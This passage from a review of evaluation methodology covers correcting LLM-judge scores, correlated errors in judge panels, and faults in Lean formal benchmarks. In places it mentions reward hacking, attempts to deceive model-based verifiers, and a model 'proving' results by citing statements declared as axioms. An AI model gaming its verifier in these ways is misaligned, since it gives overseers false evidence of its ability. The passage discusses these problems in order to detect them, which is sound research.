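In mathematics the models were almost exactly tied, but the formula with shared error rates put Gemma clearly behind. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so checking the error rates would not have clearly revealed the problem. In biology J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and sharing the error rates reversed the true order by a wide margin. Separate error rates removed most of that bias, but the 95% interval ran from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

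#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average mistake directly instead of estimating two error rates. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average) on the marked answers

Suppose a judge accepts 86% of 10,000 answers. People mark a random sample of 200 and find 80% correct, while the judge accepted 87% of the same 200. The estimated share of correct answers among all 10,000 is 86 + (80 − 87) = 79%.

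PPI++, the version in Fiedler's comparison, adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the marked answers)

With λ = 1 the estimate is 79% again, and with λ = 0 it is the human average of 80%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a verifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, λ is about 0.6, which gives 79.4% with a margin of about 4.7 points, slightly narrower than with human marks alone. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the human average.

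Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because prediction-powered inference fails when the marked answers come from a model with a different accuracy. The verifier in the earlier example overstates the stronger model's accuracy by 6 points and the weaker model's by 39. Applying the stronger model's 6-point correction to the weaker model lowers its observed accuracy from 59% to 53%, but its true accuracy is 20%. The older formula gives 20% if the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers.

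Fiedler's results show that this condition can fail badly. When evaluators can mark a random sample of each model's answers, PPI++ is safer because it requires neither equal accuracy nor equal error rates. PPI++ still overestimated the difference in biology by about 10 points, so a very poor judge remains a problem.

### Why more judges may add little

Some evaluators hope to avoid human marking by using a panel of judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the panel is no more accurate than a single judge.

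Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this dependence with nine models from seven families. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the correct one. Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, and then the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

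effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

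This task involved no mathematics, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the judgments counted as errors merely differed from the majority opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, it had 1.99 effective votes and scored 92.7%, while the best judge scored 95.5%. An evaluator would need trusted labels to know which judge was best.

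The number of effective votes measures redundancy, not accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
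| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. Its judges came from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so using different providers did not make the judges independent. Adding the five small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts had only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

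Correlated votes can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare 100 pairs of responses cast 1,000 votes, but the votes are not independent. In 28% of samples from one category, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they treated the votes as independent but not when they analysed the results by pair. This happened in at most 2% of mathematics samples. Analysing by pair takes no extra work, so evaluators should do it in any case.

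#### Weighted votes

The Dawid–Skene method, a more elaborate alternative to counting votes, estimates both the correct labels and each judge's error rates without human marks. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional labels and estimates how often each judge departs from them. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

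The Dawid–Skene method assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. If most of a panel makes the same mistake, that mistake becomes the provisional label, and the judges who made it appear reliable. Kohli found that the method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main task and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Weighting judges by their accuracy on trusted labels also helped little. Across four tests, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would achieve.

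*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines judges' scores by modelling the biases that the judges share. It uses how the scores vary together across many responses to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One version of the method treats the strongest hidden factor as the quality of the response and the others as biases, such as a preference for length. It then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor. Across twelve benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 20% to 14.6%.

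The method's weak point is the step that identifies which shared factor represents quality. If every judge on a panel strongly favours long responses, length could be the strongest shared factor, and the method would then reward it. No analysis of the scores alone can separate quality from a bias that affects all the judges in the same way. CARE suggests using a small set of human-rated responses to identify the right factor when the usual rule may fail.

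Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the others, but Kohli's aggregation experiments do not include CARE. Gupta and Joshi list the question as unresolved and note that neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning. The safest version of CARE and the correction formulas both need some human marks, so the case that a panel of judges can reduce human marking is stronger than the case that it can replace it.

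### Formal proof as arbiter

A proof assistant can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's judgement. Lean, the most widely used in this field, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof. If two graders disagree about an argument, someone can try to express it as a proof in Lean. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true.

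Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems and found several ways for the formal statement to differ from the original. A translator may omit a condition, leave out part of the question or choose the wrong kind of number. For example, (a − b) + b = a is true for all integers, but it becomes false in Lean if the translator declares a and b as natural numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2.

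The team's automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five collections, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. Most flag risky expressions, and several versions contain the same problems, so the number is not an error rate. The checks proved 398 of the faults, half of them in one collection that declared statements as axioms, which lets a model "prove" a statement by citing it.

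Faulty statements can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. A translation that omits a difficult part, however, makes a problem easier. One translation of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than the version he intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof.

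Software faults around the kernel are another risk. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success even when the kernel had not checked the proof, and at least three of the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault. Evaluators can guard against it by using a corrected version of Lean and listing the axioms behind each proof.

Translation is difficult even when the source is a textbook. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as printed or had lost their context during extraction. A statement can have several faithful translations, so a translation can differ from the reference and still be correct.

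Failure to produce a formal proof doesn't settle whether an answer is correct, because the argument may be sound but hard to express in Lean. A proof supports the answer only if the formal statement matches what the answer claims. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong.

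People can disagree about translations too. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, tested two judges on 300 pairs of informal and formal statements, half of which experts had labelled consistent and half inconsistent. The team then rechecked every pair against a single criterion and changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way. The table shows each judge's accuracy before and after the recheck, with the later figures calculated from the published recall.

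| Judge | Original labels | Rechecked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language model giving a direct verdict | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| FYAN, which compares the statements part by part | 80.7% | 81.3% |

All eight of the direct judge's apparent false alarms turned out to be real mismatches, as did 29 of FYAN's 39. Relabelling reversed the judges' ranking, although their verdicts stayed the same. FYAN's developers also chose the criterion, so an independent recheck would make the result more convincing. For an important result, a mathematician who knows Lean should compare the formal statement with the original and read the definitions it uses.

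### What to report about a verifier

Readers can resolve many disagreements between published scores if they know how each team graded the answers. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that studies of training with verifiers should report. The table groups the main items.

| Item to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The verifier's name, version and extraction settings, and the share of answers that receive a verdict | Different settings of the same program can give different verdicts |
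| For a judge, how much of the response it reads and the length limit on its output | Both can change its error rates |
| False positive and false negative rates, or J, with an interval, at the start and end of training | Errors can change as the policy's responses change |
| Results of deliberate attempts to deceive a model-based verifier | A judge can do well on ordinary responses and still be easy to exploit |
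| A trusted measure of accuracy alongside the training reward | A widening gap between them is a sign of reward hacking |
| Results from several random seeds, and from both the final and the best checkpoint | The best checkpoint can conceal a later collapse |
| The grader used for the final evaluation, named separately | A policy may have adapted to the verifier used in training |

Gupta and Joshi also recommend comparing a new reward with one that is random or depends only on format. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but the model may have seen the benchmark during training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. Results are therefore more informative when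 they come from more than one family of models and use problems published after the models were trained.

Fiedler adds that evaluators who report a judge's scores should state whether they corrected them, which formula they used, and how many human marks the correction relied on. When comparing models, they should report J for each model, an interval for the difference, and whether they used the same set of error rates for all the models. They should also explain what the interval covers, since one that reflects only the choice of test problems leaves out uncertainty about the judge. If J is low or differs greatly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever estimate looks best.

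Gupta and Joshi's last items are auditing the reference answers and releasing the individual verdicts and code. When someone later finds a wrong reference answer, other researchers can use the released verdicts and code to rescore every model without rerunning the evaluation.
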